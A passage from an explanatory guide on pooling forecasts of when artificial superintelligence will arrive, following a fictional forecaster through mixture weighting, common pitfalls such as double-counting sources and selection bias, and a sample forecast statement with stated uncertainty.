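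A mixture avoids this by applying the linear pool to the probability at every date. It is as if Nora picked one of the four forecasters at random, with chances equal to their weights, and then drew a date from that forecaster's curve. If any forecaster gives a substantial chance to a very early or very late date, the mixture keeps part of that chance. In August the AI Futures Project combined its three methods of dating the automated coder this way, with each author choosing the weights.

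Apart from the row for 2030, the entries for the three groups are Nora's rough sketches of what their views imply about ASI.

| By the end of | Nora | AI Futures Project | Metaculus | Expert panel | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 3% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 24% |
| 2035 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| 2045 | 55% | 82% | 70% | 25% | 59% |
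| 2060 | 70% | 87% | 80% | 45% | 71% |
| 2100 | 85% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 84% |

The mixture reaches 10 percent in the second half of 2028, 25 percent in 2031 and 50 percent around 2041, and it stays below 90 percent for the rest of the century.

She checks whether this curve is plausible. It implies a chance of ASI of about 6 or 7 percent a year until the end of 2030, 5 percent a year in the first half of the 2030s and 3.5 percent a year in the decade after that. The decline makes sense, because each year without ASI is evidence for the slower forecasts. If 2030 ends without ASI, the AI Futures Project's weight should drop from 30 to about 20 percent, and the panel's should rise from 25 to 31 percent. She also checks that 24 percent is lower than the chance she would give TED-AI by the same date.

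### Signs that a pool has gone wrong

If Nora had skipped the conversions, she would have pooled forecasts of different milestones. Her sources imply roughly a 75 percent chance of TED-AI, 39 percent of Metaculus's "general AI" and 7 percent of the panel's AGI by the end of 2030. Pooling those with her own 10 percent for ASI gives 35 percent, which isn't the probability of any one milestone. A typical sign of this mistake is that nobody can say what would have to happen for the pooled forecast to come true.

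Counting one source twice is harder to notice. The linear pool was 22.5 percent with equal weights, but it would have been 32 percent if Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had each counted as a separate source. Mother Jones quotes alarmed statements from Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra, but also points out how small their circle is. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra's employer, METR, wrote the report that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts. Several forecasts that change in the same week probably have a common source. For each one, Nora can ask which report would have to be wrong for the forecaster to change their mind. If two forecasts depend on the same report, they should share a weight.

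People also tend to choose experts who agree with them. If Nora had dismissed the AI Futures Project as alarmist, she would have got 12.5 percent, close to the 10 percent she started with, and might have taken that as confirmation. A selection is suspicious if every outside forecast is within a few points of your own, or if you know why each forecaster you excluded is unreliable but have never looked for the same faults in the ones you kept. A good precaution is to include at least one competent forecaster whose number you would dislike.

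Her calculator shows 23.75 percent, which she rounds to "about 25 percent" because the weights and conversions are guesses, and changing them within reason moves the answer by ten points. (It matches the running example only by coincidence.) Reporting 23.75 percent would make sense only if she would do something differently at 22 percent.

People may also be tempted to update on every announcement. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast five days after METR's report, warning that they had hurried and might have made modelling errors. Zvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also points out that when progress is exponential, a small change in its acceleration can move the predicted date a lot. Someone whose forecast moves in the same direction on every big news day is probably reacting to headlines.

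Nora decides to revise her timeline every quarter, as the AI Futures Project said in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it planned to do. She will revise it sooner if evidence is strong enough to change a decision before the next scheduled date. Each time, she records the old figure, the new one and which input changed.

### A statement other people can use

A published timeline should let readers work out what the forecaster believes and how much of it is borrowed from others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives the example of someone who has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a published framework, and suggests that they report the resulting median, say how little time they spent, and admit that they don't know whether they accept all the framework's assumptions. Nora's statement is based on more work, but it needs the same kind of admission.

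> As of 1 December 2026, I give artificial superintelligence about a 25 percent chance of arriving by 31 December 2030, allowing for any slowdown. I use the AI Futures Project's definition, which requires an AI to exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. My 10th percentile is late 2028, my 25th is 2031, my median is about 2040 and my 75th is in the 2070s, with about 15 percent left for dates after 2100 or never. My independent impression is only 10 percent by the end of 2030. I raised it by deferring to the AI Futures Project (30 percent of the weight), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (25 percent) and Metaculus (20 percent). I converted their forecasts to this milestone myself, and other reasonable weights would give anything from about 12 to 35 percent. The AI Futures Project's figure relies heavily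 on METR's report about Anthropic, and I can't check the data that Anthropic removed from it. I would go above 35 percent if outside evaluators found a similar AI-driven speed-up at a second company and AI matched the best researchers at choosing experiments. I would go down if the length of real tasks that AI can finish inside companies kept growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest, or if governments enforced long waits between models. If 2028 ends without superintelligence and I have learned nothing else, my figure for the end of 2030 will fall to about 13 percent. I will next revise this forecast in March 2027.
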